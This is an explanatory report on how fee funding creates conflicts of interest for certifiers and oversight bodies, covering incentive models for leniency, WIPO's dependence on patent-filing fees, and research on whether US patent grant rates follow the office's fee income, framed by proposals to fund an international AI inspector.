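# Fee-funded international bodies and conflicts of interest in paid certification

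## What does it mean for an oversight body to live on fees?

A fee-funded oversight body gets most of its income from charges on the people or firms that use it or that it judges. Many patent offices are funded this way, as are the agencies that rate bonds, the societies that inspect ships and some of the inspectors behind sustainability labels. Other oversight bodies are funded by governments. Governments can weaken a body that depends on them by paying late or not at all, and a body that depends on firms may start trying to please them. Proposals for an international inspector of AI companies have revived this old problem, because the inspector would need a source of income.

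### Where the money comes from

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) describes the three sources of money that international organisations draw on, and the drawbacks of each. Assessed contributions are compulsory payments from member states. Voluntary contributions are whatever governments or private donors choose to give, and donors often earmark them for a particular project or place. Fees are charges for a service or a verdict, such as a patent filing or an inspection. Curl groups them with royalties and publication sales as "self-funding". Earmarked contributions were the largest source of revenue across the UN system in 2019, at $32.9 billion of $57 billion, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *The way in which the UN is financed*.

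Assessed contributions can arrive late or not at all, even though states' legal duty to pay them makes them look like the safest of the three. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China 20%, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so the UN depends on two governments for more than two-fifths of this income. China did not finish paying its 2025 share until 29 October 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), and by February 2026 the United States had paid about $160 million against nearly $4 billion in total arrears. In May 2026 the UN's senior management official, Catherine Pollard, warned member states that cash for the regular budget would last only until the middle of August. The UN's account of her briefing, *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), also describes a rule that made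 the shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even money they had never paid in, so when unpaid dues forced it to underspend, the resulting credits cut its income the next year. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) reports that the General Assembly suspended that part of the rule in the summer for a four-year trial. By then the UN had adopted a 2026 budget that largely followed a proposal to cut resources by 15% and posts by almost 19%, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

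The main penalty for a state that does not pay its UN contributions is losing its General Assembly vote after two years of arrears, as Venezuela has. A large contributor can stay just within that limit and still do a great deal of damage by falling behind on its payments, even if it doesn't object to any particular UN decision. A government that did object could withhold payment to put pressure on the UN.

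Voluntary contributions are even easier to withdraw. By Curl's figures, they supply over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's. Some observers suspected the WHO of delaying its declaration of a coronavirus emergency for fear of losing Chinese contributions. Nobody has proved this, but a body with assured funding would not have attracted the suspicion so easily. Curl advises that a new AI organisation should be able to do its core work without voluntary contributions.

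Fees are usually a secondary source of income for international bodies. The International Telecommunication Union got 20.9% of its 2024 budget from publication sales, radio filing fees and similar charges. The main exception is the World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles international patent applications and gets almost all its income from applicants' fees.

### Certifiers, scheme owners, accreditors

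Private inspection divides the work among three roles. A certifier examines a firm, product or project and states whether it meets a standard. A scheme owner writes the standard and owns the label, often without inspecting anything itself. An accreditor checks the certifiers and licenses them; ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, calls this the formal recognition of a certification body by an independent body. The roles can overlap. ERA's *Scheme owner*, a glossary page from the EU's railway agency, reproduces ISO's definition, under which the owner may be a government, a trade association or the certifier itself. Often the firm pays the certifier and the certifier pays for its licence, so an accreditor can be funded by fees from the certifiers it polices.

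Capture is a persistent shift in an oversight body's decisions toward the interests of those it oversees, rather than a single lenient verdict. Economists sometimes use the word more narrowly. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) uses it for a certifier that accepts payment for a false endorsement. Capture does not require a fee, because a firm can also tempt regulators on government salaries with the promise of a lucrative job later. In the model in De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023), a firm may do better with such promises than with immediate bribes, because every visible hire shows the remaining regulators that the firm rewards leniency.

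### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier called Northgate tests industrial boilers for twenty manufacturers. Each pays $200,000 a year, half of which covers the cost of testing, and each will probably stay for ten more years. Ignoring interest, each manufacturer is worth $1 million to Northgate, and all twenty are worth $20 million. One manufacturer's new boiler fails the test. If Northgate reports the failure, that manufacturer will move to another certifier. If Northgate passes the boiler and the truth comes out, nobody will trust its certificates and all twenty will leave.

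Leniency pays when

F > p × L

where F is the future fees (net of costs) that a favourable verdict keeps, p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss that exposure would bring. Here F is $1 million and L is $20 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million and Northgate does better to fail the boiler. At 2% the expected loss is $400,000 and it does better to pass it. The balance tips at 5%.

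*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) derives the same kind of condition for rating agencies: an agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds the loss it expects from damage to its reputation. It makes the convenient assumption, stated openly, that investors can tell after an investment fails whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Buyers of boilers can rarely tell, because a boiler can burst for reasons that no test would have caught, and a certifier can nearly always blame bad luck. So p is probably smaller in practice than these models suggest.

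### Five facts about a fee

The danger of a fee depends on who chooses the certifier, who sets the price, whether the income depends on the verdict, whether a rival certifier is available, and how few payers supply the income. Northgate's calculations change with each of these factors.

A manufacturer's power to take its fees elsewhere does more harm than the fees themselves. In many markets, from financial accounts to timber and food safety, the auditor is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to the audited firm" (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). If a public agency instead assigned Northgate to its manufacturers, the manufacturer with the bad boiler would still pay but could not dismiss Northgate. Northgate would then lose no fees by giving an honest verdict, and F would fall to zero.

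A low price creates a different temptation, to skip the work. A test costs Northgate $100,000, and with $20 million at stake, skipping it would pay only if the chance of discovery were below one in two hundred. If the manufacturers haggle the fee down to $105,000, the margin shrinks to $5,000 a year per manufacturer, the whole business is worth $1 million, and skipping the test pays at any chance of discovery below one in ten. Something like this seems to have happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a pollution audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it costs to take the readings. Strausz's theoretical work gives the general result that honest certification needs a price well above cost, in some conditions even above what a profit-maximising monopolist would charge. But a certifier that sets its own price can extort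 captive customers, and letting a government set the price gives that government power over the certifier's budget.

A contingent fee is one whose amount or repetition depends on a favourable verdict. The prospect of repeat fees tempted Northgate at the outset, but the amount can also tempt it, even when the agency makes the assignments. If a manufacturer owes the $200,000 only when its boiler passes, Northgate immediately loses $200,000 with every honest failure, and leniency is again profitable wherever the chance of exposure is under 1%. The standard remedy is to charge the fee in advance, whatever the result. Bolton and colleagues find that in their model this removes a rating agency's reason to inflate its ratings. But customers can still shop around for a better verdict, and they warn that a rating agency that has already been paid may take less care over its work. A certifier like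 Northgate would also still want the customer back next year.

Certifier shopping means choosing the certifier expected to be most lenient, so it requires more than one. If Northgate has no rival, a manufacturer whose boiler fails has to fix it and pay Northgate to test it again. Contrary to the usual presumption in favour of competition, some theoretical work favours a single certifier. Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies serve investors worse than one over a broad range of conditions, despite the extra information in a second rating. Strausz argues that a single certifier can stay honest while charging less, because it has the whole market's future fees to lose. Both results depend on a certifier losing its customers if it is caught lying. If the law requires a Northgate certificate and nobody else issues one, manufacturers cannot leave after a scandal, so most of the $20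 million is not at risk. A legal monopoly therefore needs some other deterrent, such as a supervisor who can dismiss its managers.

The incentive to be lenient also depends on the number of payers. With five equal manufacturers instead of twenty, Northgate has only $5 million to lose, and leniency toward one of them is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20%. With two manufacturers the threshold is 50%, and with n equal payers it is 1/n. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo made a version of this argument about auditors in 1981. According to the summary in Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), the profits from one client give that client bargaining power, while the profits from all the others act as a bond against cheating. Simunic and Stein found the argument rather mechanical, partly because it rests on a learning curve in auditing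 that nobody had demonstrated.

The evidence is less clear than the arithmetic. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied US companies that the five largest accounting firms audited in 1996. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up even 0.2% of a whole firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, those that mattered more to their office were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive the year, contrary to what we would expect if dependence made auditors lenient. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the bigger lawsuits and worse publicity that follow a botched audit of a large company, so L grows along with F. Their paper predates the collapse of Enron and the disgrace of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and it describes a country where investors sue auditors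 for enormous sums. An inspector that nobody can sue has less to fear from its biggest customer's failure. For ratings, Bolton and colleagues predict the opposite pattern, with the largest and most regular issuers treated most leniently.

### Three complaints that sound alike

The inequality covers only biased verdicts, such as when a boiler fails inspection but gets its certificate anyway. Fees can distort oversight in other ways, and critics who say that an inspector is in the industry's pocket may mean one of those.

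Northgate could report every measurement truthfully and still approve dangerous boilers if the standard calls for walls that are too thin. The fault then lies with whoever wrote the standard. A scheme owner that earns a royalty on each certificate has a reason to write a standard that most manufacturers can meet. Neither random assignment of inspectors nor a fixed fee would solve this problem, because the inspectors are already honest.

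Even if Northgate's standard is strict and its verdicts are accurate, its managers might still lobby against a law to replace boilers with electric heat pumps, because a country without boilers doesn't need a boiler certifier. A body that funds itself by licensing an activity benefits when there is more of that activity. This can bias its advice on whether the activity should go ahead at all, even if its test results are unaffected.

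Evidence on one of these complaints does not settle the others. Unannounced re-inspections can expose false verdicts, but they don't test whether the standard is adequate or whether the industry should exist. To judge the standard, somebody has to compare it with the harm it is meant to prevent. A body's bias toward growth is harder to detect, and the surest protection is probably to let people whose salaries do not depend on the outcome decide whether to expand the activity.

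### Independent of whom?

ISO (2020) lists impartiality and independence as separate terms in its vocabulary for inspection and certification, and everyday usage also separates them. Impartiality is about how someone judges and independence is about their ties to others, and a person can have one without the other. A claim of independence is incomplete unless it specifies from whom. Reynolds and Francis note that the Cohen Commission, which reported to the American accounting profession in 1978, thought complete independence was impossible in practice for auditors because the client hires and pays them. UN officials don't have that tie, but in May 2026 they could not count on cash for salaries beyond August.

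Curl recommends that an AI organisation combine assessed contributions with its own income, perhaps including audit fees, so that the governments it is bound to upset cannot shut it down. Audit fees would make the organisation less dependent on those governments but dependent on the companies it audits. In Curl's survey, the US Federal Reserve comes closest to avoiding both problems. It is funded by interest on assets it owns, so it needs neither an annual grant from Congress nor fees from the banks it supervises. An inspection body cannot copy this arrangement without a central bank's power to create money.

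## What has living on filing fees done to the World Intellectual Property Organization?

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is a UN agency in Geneva that administers treaties on patents, trademarks, designs and copyright. It gets about 96% of its income from fees, most of them from companies seeking patents in several countries at once. In the summer of 2026, during the UN's cash crisis, WIPO's member states were discussing its record reserves. WIPO never decides whether an invention deserves a patent, so it is a better example of how fees affect an organisation's independence and priorities than of how they affect its decisions on applications.

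### What the fee buys

There is no worldwide patent. An inventor who wants protection in Japan, Brazil and Canada needs a patent from each, and normally has only twelve months after the first filing at home to apply abroad. The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which more than 150 countries have joined, gives the inventor more time. A single application, usually filed at the home patent office, counts as a filing in every member country. One of the larger patent offices then searches for earlier inventions and gives a non-binding opinion on whether the invention looks patentable. WIPO checks the paperwork, translates parts of the file, publishes the application 18 months after the first filing and passes it to national offices. About 30 months after the first filing, the applicant has to choose which countries are worth pursuing and pay each of their offices, which grant or refuse the patent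 under their own law. In *A New Era for WIPO Patents* (Watts, 2026), Laura Peter, who took charge of patents at WIPO in October 2026, says applicants gain more time and information to decide where they want protection.

The basic charge is 1,330 Swiss francs, plus 15 francs for each page over 30 and minus up to 300 francs for filing electronically, according to the fee schedule in WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27*. The applicant pays the home office and the searching office separately. WIPO records its own fee in its accounts when it publishes the application, years before most national offices reach a decision, and keeps the money whatever they decide.

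The Madrid system does something similar for trademarks. A company with a trademark at home asks, through its home trademark office, to extend it to other member countries. WIPO checks the form of the request and the classification of the goods, enters the mark in an international register and notifies the countries the company has chosen. Each country has 12 or 18 months to refuse, and if it does not, the mark is protected there. The owner pays WIPO again every ten years to renew. Renewals brought in 26.4 million of the 84.1 million francs WIPO earned from Madrid in 2024, or nearly a third.

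WIPO's income depends on the number of filings, so it has a reason to want more of them. Unlike the boiler certifier Northgate, it has nothing to gain from leniency, because it earns the same from a worthless invention as from a brilliant one. National patent offices can gain from leniency, since many of them collect further fees after a grant.

### Where the money comes from

WIPO budgets for two years at a time. For 2026/27 it expects income of 945 million francs and plans to spend 885 million. Accounting for depreciation and long-term staff benefits reduces the expected surplus to 7.6 million.

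| Source | Income in 2026/27 (million francs) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PCT (patents) | 717.7 | 75.9% |
| Madrid (trademarks) | 168.3 | 17.8% |
| Hague (industrial designs) | 17.1 | 1.8% |
| Lisbon (geographical names for products) | 0.25 | under 0.1% |
| Member states' contributions | 35.2 | 3.7% |
| Arbitration, publications and other | 6.5 | 0.7% |

These forecasts are deliberately cautious. WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, told member states that they contain a buffer of around 6%, according to WIPO's *Report* (2025) on the budget committee's meeting that May. In the previous two years the operating surplus reached 144.1 million francs, 75.7 million more than planned, and investment gains took the total to 224.5 million. WIPO's *Draft Report* (2026) on the following year's meeting includes a statement by China that net assets had reached a record 880 million francs, about as much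 as WIPO spends in two years. Some of that is tied up in land and buildings, but WIPO's target for its reserves is only 233 million.

A few countries supply most of the patent filings. Of the 273,900 international applications in 2024, Chinese applicants filed 25.6%, Americans 19.7% and Japanese 17.7%, or 63% together. South Korea and Germany bring the total to 78%. Individual companies account for far less. Huawei topped WIPO's 2024 ranking of applicants with about 6,600 published applications, roughly 2.4% of the total, and the top five (Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, LG Electronics and the battery maker CATL) had about 7% between them. Any of them could leave, because a company can still apply directly to each country within twelve months of its first filing, but losing one would have little effect on WIPO's income. A certifier of frontier AI would have only a handful of paying customers,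 so it would depend much more on each one.

WIPO is more exposed to a general fall in filings. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) reported that Francis Gurry, Tang's predecessor, had warned governments about relying so heavily on the PCT, which then brought in 75% of revenue. Eight years later the share is 76%. Filings grew by about a quarter between 2015 and 2020 and have been flat since. WIPO expects American filings to keep falling, from 58,839 in 2022 to 52,410 in 2027, while Chinese filings rise to about 75,000.

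### How fees crowded out dues

Before the PCT opened in 1978, WIPO had no patent fees and relied on dues from member states and fees from its older registration systems, chiefly for trademarks. The PCT received only 459 applications in its first year. Filings then grew several hundredfold while dues stayed flat. Tang said in 2025 that WIPO had not raised dues in over 25 years.

In 2017 WIPO proposed cutting governments' annual contributions by 10%, which would have reduced them to 3.8% of its income (Saez, 2017, *WIPO Proposes 10 Percent Cut In Governments’ Annual Contributions*). The United States, Pakistan and a group of Asian and Pacific countries asked why, and the cut did not go ahead. The contributions' share of income has fallen to 3.7% anyway, because fee income kept growing.

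The dues that governments pay to WIPO are tiny for a UN agency. The five largest contributors (France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) each owe 1.14 million francs a year. China owes 456,000, the same as Denmark, and the poorest countries owe 1,424. To replace WIPO's entire income with dues, governments would have to pay nearly 27 times as much as they do now.

### Why patent applicants pay for copyright and cheese

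WIPO's treaties are legally separate. The countries that belong to each one form a "union" with its own assembly, and WIPO keeps accounts for each. Four unions (PCT, Madrid, Hague and Lisbon) charge fees. The rest, including those for the main copyright treaty and the classification of inventions, have almost nobody to charge and rely on states' dues. WIPO groups these unions together in its accounts.

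WIPO first charges each union its direct costs, such as processing applications, along with a share of administration that depends mainly on staff numbers. That leaves 280.9 million francs of shared costs in 2026/27, including much of WIPO's development work. Only unions whose reserves exceed their target contribute to these costs, according to a rule that WIPO calls "capacity to pay":

union's payment = shared costs × (I − D) / S

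where I is the union's income, D is its direct costs, and S is the sum of I − D over all the contributing unions. The PCT union has 363.0 million francs left after direct costs and the Madrid union has 29.1 million, so S is 392.1 million. The PCT union therefore pays 92.6% of the shared costs, or 260.0 million francs, and the Madrid union pays the other 20.8 million.

More than a third of PCT income goes to shared costs. After paying these, the PCT union still has a surplus of 66.6 million francs, which covers deficits of 32.4 million in the unions that rely on dues, 22.0 million in the Hague union, 3.3 million in the Lisbon union and 1.4 million in the Madrid union. An international patent application brings WIPO about 1,360 francs on average and costs it about 565 to process. Much of the difference pays for things that patent applicants did not ask for, such as copyright committees, training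 courses and help for national offices.

Member states have argued for years about who should cover such deficits, and mostly about one of the smallest, that of the Lisbon system. Lisbon protects names that tie a product to a place, such as those of many European cheeses. It received 23 applications in 2024, and WIPO budgeted for 80 a year in 2026/27, although its own trend line pointed to 65 and 69. WIPO expects 250,000 francs in fees against direct costs of 3.7 million. According to Saez, the United States began pushing for a new allocation method after a small group of 28 countries adopted a revised Lisbon treaty. It argued that successful unions should not have to cover Lisbon's losses.

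Money can hardly be the whole reason for this objection, because the Hague union's deficit is nearly seven times as large and has attracted much less anger. The United States belongs to the Hague union but not to the Lisbon union, and American food producers want to keep using names that Europeans regard as theirs. The accounting dispute is partly about whether WIPO should promote this kind of protection at all.

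At the June 2026 meeting, France argued that profitable parts of WIPO must support the others as long as there is an overall surplus. Iran, Cameroon and the Czech Republic also defended the current method, while Sweden wanted each union to cover its own costs in the longer term. France showed interest in a Swiss idea for a single budget, but the United States refused to support it. WIPO's *List of Decisions Adopted by the Program and Budget Committee* (2026) records that the committee postponed the question to 2027. The year before, the committee had postponed it to 2026.

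Patent applicants have no vote in these decisions. Sweden's principle is fairer to them, but it would leave some of WIPO's treaties unfunded unless governments raised their dues.

### Did fees free WIPO from governments?

Those who think so usually point to a dispute in 2012. That spring Fox News reported that WIPO had sent computers and other equipment to the patent offices of North Korea and Iran, both under UN sanctions. WIPO had long supplied such equipment routinely to poorer countries, and it had not consulted the Security Council's sanctions committees before sending these shipments. Leading Republicans and Democrats on the US House Foreign Affairs Committee opened an inquiry and complained that Gurry would not let WIPO staff testify.

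In a report that September, two outside reviewers engaged by WIPO, Stig Edqvist and John Barker, concluded that UN sanctions bind states and so did not directly bind WIPO. But they could not understand how WIPO had persuaded itself that its members would support sending equipment to these two countries. WIPO stopped supplying hardware and promised to check future work in countries under sanctions. In 2014 member states gave Gurry a second term.

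This could be read as the behaviour of a secretariat that no longer needed governments' money and had stopped asking their permission. American dues are about 0.24% of WIPO's income. Congress later ordered the State Department to withhold 15% of American contributions from UN agencies that protect whistleblowers inadequately. For WIPO, that would be about 171,000 francs a year. Withholding the same percentage from the UN itself would remove a much larger share of its income.

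American companies pay WIPO far more than their government does, probably over 70 million francs a year in patent fees. The US government cannot easily use that as leverage. It could threaten to leave the PCT, but American applicants would then lose the extra time they pay for.

It is harder to show that fees caused the shipments. In 2007 the UN Development Programme faced American accusations over its spending in North Korea, even though it depends on voluntary contributions from governments. Within a few months it suspended its entire programme there, which went further than WIPO's response. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that fees had less effect on what WIPO's staff did beforehand than on how severely governments could punish the organization afterwards.

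### Do fees tilt WIPO toward patent holders?

Critics of WIPO have long suspected that it gives the most weight to the views of the companies that pay for it. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil, with the support of other developing countries, proposed a Development Agenda for the organization. They argued that WIPO treated stronger protection of intellectual property as a goal in itself, although poorer countries sometimes needed the freedom to limit it, for example to obtain cheaper medicines. In 2007 member states adopted 45 recommendations and set up a committee to follow them through.

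WIPO's current plans give them some support. The organisation describes applicants as customers and sets aside 24.6 million francs for customer service and for marketing intended "to drive growth and revenue". It lists a drop in filings and a loss of confidence in intellectual property among its main risks, and plans to respond to the latter with outreach to new audiences such as young people. Before joining WIPO, Peter held the second-highest post at the US patent office. She gave her October interview to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and called it an important partner. None of this is improper, but an organisation that depends on fees from patent applications is unlikely to ask whether the world has too many patents.

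WIPO might behave in much the same way without the fees. Its founding convention of 1967 made promoting the protection of intellectual property one of its main purposes, eleven years before the first application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. Many of its officials come from patent offices, and the rich countries that wanted strong protection had influence at WIPO before their companies' fees were funding it.

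Development spending is also mixed evidence of whether WIPO favours those who pay its fees. WIPO has budgeted 207 million francs for development in 2026/27, or 23.4% of its total budget, up from 21.4% in the previous one, and patent applicants pay for most of this. A body that served only its payers would have little reason to spend so much on development. But WIPO defines development spending as anything it provides to developing and transition countries and not to rich ones. The total therefore includes both a course that teaches inventors to file patents and advice to a government on how to limit them. Tang told the 2025 committee that WIPO does not give handouts and that it helps countries build "ecosystems where IP can thrive". If he is right about the effect, some of this spending will eventually lead to more filings. Projects under the Development Agenda get 4.5 million francs, about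 half a percent of the budget.

The 2025 budget debates offer a rough test of who gets their way. *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* (Izquierdo) reports that the United States proposed removing every reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals from the budget, lowering the Lisbon forecasts and budget, and deleting a new Development Acceleration Fund. The committee could not agree and passed all three proposals to the member states' assemblies, according to WIPO's *List of Decisions Adopted by the Program and Budget Committee* (2025). The budget that the assemblies approved in July still contains the development goals and the forecast of 80 Lisbon applications a year. It also contains an "Innovation, Creativity and Development Acceleration Program", which appears to be the disputed fund renamed. The United States, whose companies file a fifth of all applications, therefore seems to have won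 very little.

Developing countries did not get everything they wanted. Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico led a proposal to let the regular budget pay for Indigenous representatives to attend WIPO's committee on traditional knowledge if a voluntary fund ran out. WIPO could easily have afforded this, but according to Izquierdo, the sponsors withdrew the proposal because some governments feared setting a precedent. In June 2026 Latin American countries argued that WIPO's reserves were large enough to pay for more development work. Nigeria wanted WIPO's performance to be judged against the Development Agenda's recommendations, and warned that budget choices can quietly weaken priorities that members have agreed on. The African group, though, also praised WIPO's finances and said "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

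A treaty that members adopted in 2024 is probably the best evidence that WIPO doesn't simply obey those who pay its fees. It requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, on which their inventions are based. Much of the drug and biotechnology industry had resisted the idea, and members did eventually agree to it, though it took them about 25 years. Overall, WIPO's behavior looks more like a preference for intellectual property in general, including kinds that earn it almost nothing, than like deference to Huawei or Qualcomm.

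### What governments still control

Governments elect the director general and approve every budget, and the assembly of PCT members sets the patent fee. This is good evidence against the view that WIPO has escaped its members' control or become beholden to its customers. The current fee schedule dates from July 2008, and a secretariat free to set its own prices would probably have raised the basic fee in the 18 years since.

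This control is limited because members normally decide by consensus, so a few can block a change. Under WIPO's treaties, if members fail to adopt a new budget, the previous one continues at the same level, and applicants keep paying fees. A government that dislikes something WIPO does can achieve little by withholding its dues, so it has to persuade the other members to end the activity.

Members could also cut the patent fee, and the surpluses are large enough to allow it. But few governments have much reason to want a cut. They are supposed to keep WIPO's pursuit of more filings in check, yet they also benefit from those filings. Rich countries have kept their dues flat for a quarter of a century, and poorer ones receive training, software and advice worth many times what they pay.

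## Do patent offices and drug regulators that live on fees approve too much?

Only the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) can grant an American patent, and only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new medicine for sale in the United States. Unlike Northgate's boiler makers, an unhappy applicant cannot take its money elsewhere. But applicants' fees pay for nearly all of the patent office's work and about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines, so they might still influence decisions. The patent office earns much more from an application it grants than from one it refuses. The FDA charges for an application whatever the outcome, but every five years it negotiates with the drug industry over how fast it should decide. Both arrangements seem to do some damage, though in patents, giving examiners too little time for each application probably does more.

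### What a granted patent is worth to the office

The USPTO's income, unlike WIPO's, depends on its own decisions. For fiscal 2027 the office expects $4,473 million in patent fees, $687 million in trademark fees and no net funding from taxpayers, according to USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026). The law lets it collect only enough to cover its total costs, but it can price each service above or below cost. To encourage innovation, it charges less than cost to examine an application, according to USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). It sets maintenance fees, which the owner of a granted patent pays to keep it in force, above cost. These fees supply about half of all patent income.

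USPTO's *Current fee schedule* sets lower fees for small entities (individuals, small firms and nonprofits) and even lower fees for micro entities, such as inventors with modest incomes and few earlier applications.

| Stage | Large company | Small entity | Micro entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, search and examination | $2,000 | $800 | $400 |
| Issue of the patent | $1,290 | $516 | $258 |
| Maintenance at 3.5 years | $2,150 | $860 | $430 |
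| Maintenance at 7.5 years | $4,040 | $1,616 | $808 |
| Maintenance at 11.5 years | $8,280 | $3,312 | $1,656 |
| Total | $17,760 | $7,104 | $3,552 |

A large company that applies for a patent on a new chip pays $2,000 at the start. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, put the average cost of an examination at about $4,200 in 2016, and it has probably risen since. If the office refuses the patent, it therefore loses at least $2,200. If it grants the patent and the company pays every maintenance fee, the office receives another $15,760.

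Many owners let their patents lapse rather than pay every maintenance fee. *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) uses data from 1983 to 2010, in which owners paid the first fee on about 85% of patents, the second on 63% and the third on 44%. At those rates, a grant to a large company brings in about $9,300 on average, enough to cover the loss on that examination and three others.

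In the boiler example's terms, F is about $9,300, and L, the loss from exposure, is close to zero. Nobody fines the office for granting a bad patent. A competitor has to pay $51,875 for a full review of up to 20 of the patent's claims by the office's own trial board. If the board cancels the patent, the office loses only future maintenance fees. The office has also begun to turn away more of these challenges at its own discretion. Darrell Issa, who chairs the House subcommittee on intellectual property, complained in September 2026 that this undercuts the purpose of the law that created the challenges, according to IPWatchdog's *Issa Hesitant to Renew USPTO Fee-Setting Authority Amid PTAB Changes* (2026).

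The temptation is weaker than this arithmetic implies, however. Only the $1,290 issue fee arrives promptly. The largest payment comes more than eleven years after the grant, by which time the officials who were in charge when the patent was granted have probably left. The office also can't freely spend what it collects, because Congress decides each year how much it may use. Until 2004, Congress routinely allowed it less than it took in.

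### Did grant rates follow the money?

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, two American law professors, have done much of the research on this question. Their 2013 study uses a change in how the US patent office was funded. Fees had covered about half of its costs until 1991, when Congress raised them by roughly 70% and made the office depend on them almost entirely. Because the quality of applications also changes over time, Frakes and Wasserman tested whether grant rates rose more for the kinds of patent that bring in the most money, rather than just comparing overall rates before and after 1991. Owners of semiconductor patents paid the first maintenance fee about 94% of the time, and owners of patents on amusement devices only 62%. If fees influenced the office, its grant rate for semiconductors should have risen relative to that for amusement devices. The rate for large companies should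 also have risen relative to that for small entities, which paid half price at the time.

After the reform, grant rates rose more in fields with higher renewal rates, and large companies gained on small entities. The data cover 37 fields of technology, with an average grant rate of 70%. For every ten points by which one field's renewal rate exceeded another's, its grant rate rose by 5.9 percentage points more. The difference was 6.8 points between the quarter of fields with the highest renewal rates and the quarter with the lowest. The grant rate for large companies rose by 6.4 points relative to that for small entities. If this is right, the discount that Congress meant to help small inventors has also given the office a reason to favour their larger rivals.

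The gaps were wider when the office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman calculated a "sustainability score" for each year, roughly the office's income from granted patents divided by the net cost of examining its backlog. When the score improved by about a quarter, the extra rise in grant rates for a field with a ten-point higher renewal rate shrank by 2.9 points. The gaps were also narrower up to 2003, when Congress was diverting some of the fees to other programmes and an extra grant was worth less to the office. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the office's managers distort decisions mainly when they cannot otherwise pay for the work, rather than to enlarge the office. Their later paper, *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (2014), found that an office short of income gives some technologies higher grant rates, shorter waits or both.

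Frakes and Wasserman tested their 2013 result carefully. Grant rates were not already diverging in this way before 1991, and the result holds when they drop any single field, or all the fields in which the courts had recently widened what an inventor can patent. But the gaps opened only in the mid-1990s, several years after the reform. Frakes and Wasserman attribute the delay to the first twelve-year maintenance fees, which arrived at about that time and eased the office's finances for a while. This is plausible, but the delay leaves more room for other causes. Favouring high-renewal fields is also an odd response to a cash shortage, since approving semiconductor applications over those for amusement devices brings in no extra money for three and a half years. Favouring large companies makes more sense, because their higher issue fee arrives at once. The study measures differences between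 groups, so it cannot be used to estimate how many patents the office would have refused if it had been funded by taxes.

The USPTO commissioned its own study from two academic economists, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Adam Jaffe, and reported their conclusion that deferring about half of examination costs to maintenance fees does not affect examination decisions. The office obviously preferred this answer, but it may be compatible with Frakes and Wasserman's findings. Their data stop in 2010, before the office could set its own fees or count on keeping any surplus. The office expects to hold a patent reserve of $1,557 million by the end of fiscal 2027, enough for more than four months of spending. If the bias arises only when money is short, there should be less of it now.

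### Too little time and too many second tries

Frakes and Wasserman have studied two other reasons why the office might grant too many patents. One is that it can't reject an application for good, but can end the repeat filings by granting a patent. A rejected applicant can pay $1,500 for another round of examination and $2,860 for each round after that, or file a follow-up application. Repeat filings grew from 11% of applications in 1980 to about 40% in 2016, and the fees for them have fallen well short of the cost of handling them.

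In *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman compared fields in which rejected applicants often file again, such as software and surgical instruments, with fields in which they seldom do. Grant rates in the two groups moved together in the early 1990s. Between 1994 and 1995, as the office's finances worsened, a gap of about 11 points opened in favour of the fields with frequent repeat filings, and by 2008 it had reached 16. Over the same period, repeat filings in those fields fell relative to the others, as they would if the office was granting patents to get rid of persistent applicants.

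The effect of repeat requests is hard to separate from that of maintenance fees, because both gaps opened in the mid-1990s and both track the office's finances. The 2013 result holds after controlling for repeat requests, but nobody has cleanly measured how much each effect contributes. This matters for reform because abolishing the issue fee would not remove the incentive to grant a patent to an applicant who would otherwise keep filing requests.

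The other reason is that examiners are short of time. A US examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search for earlier inventions and the arguments with the applicant's lawyer. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can document a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. The office also allows examiners less time with each promotion. For an artificial intelligence application, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours for a junior examiner to 23.4 for one at the top of the scale.

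Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. By the top grade, an examiner searched less and granted patents at a rate 13 to 29% higher than at the bottom grade. Easier applications do not explain the increase, because the office distributes applications at random within each unit. Experience does not explain it either, because examiners' grant rates tended to fall as they gained experience between promotions. When inventors also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, the applications that American examiners had granted after a promotion were less likely to succeed there, which suggests that many of the extra grants were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would grant about 40,000 fewer patents a year, a fall of roughly 20%,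 if every examiner had as much time as a junior one.

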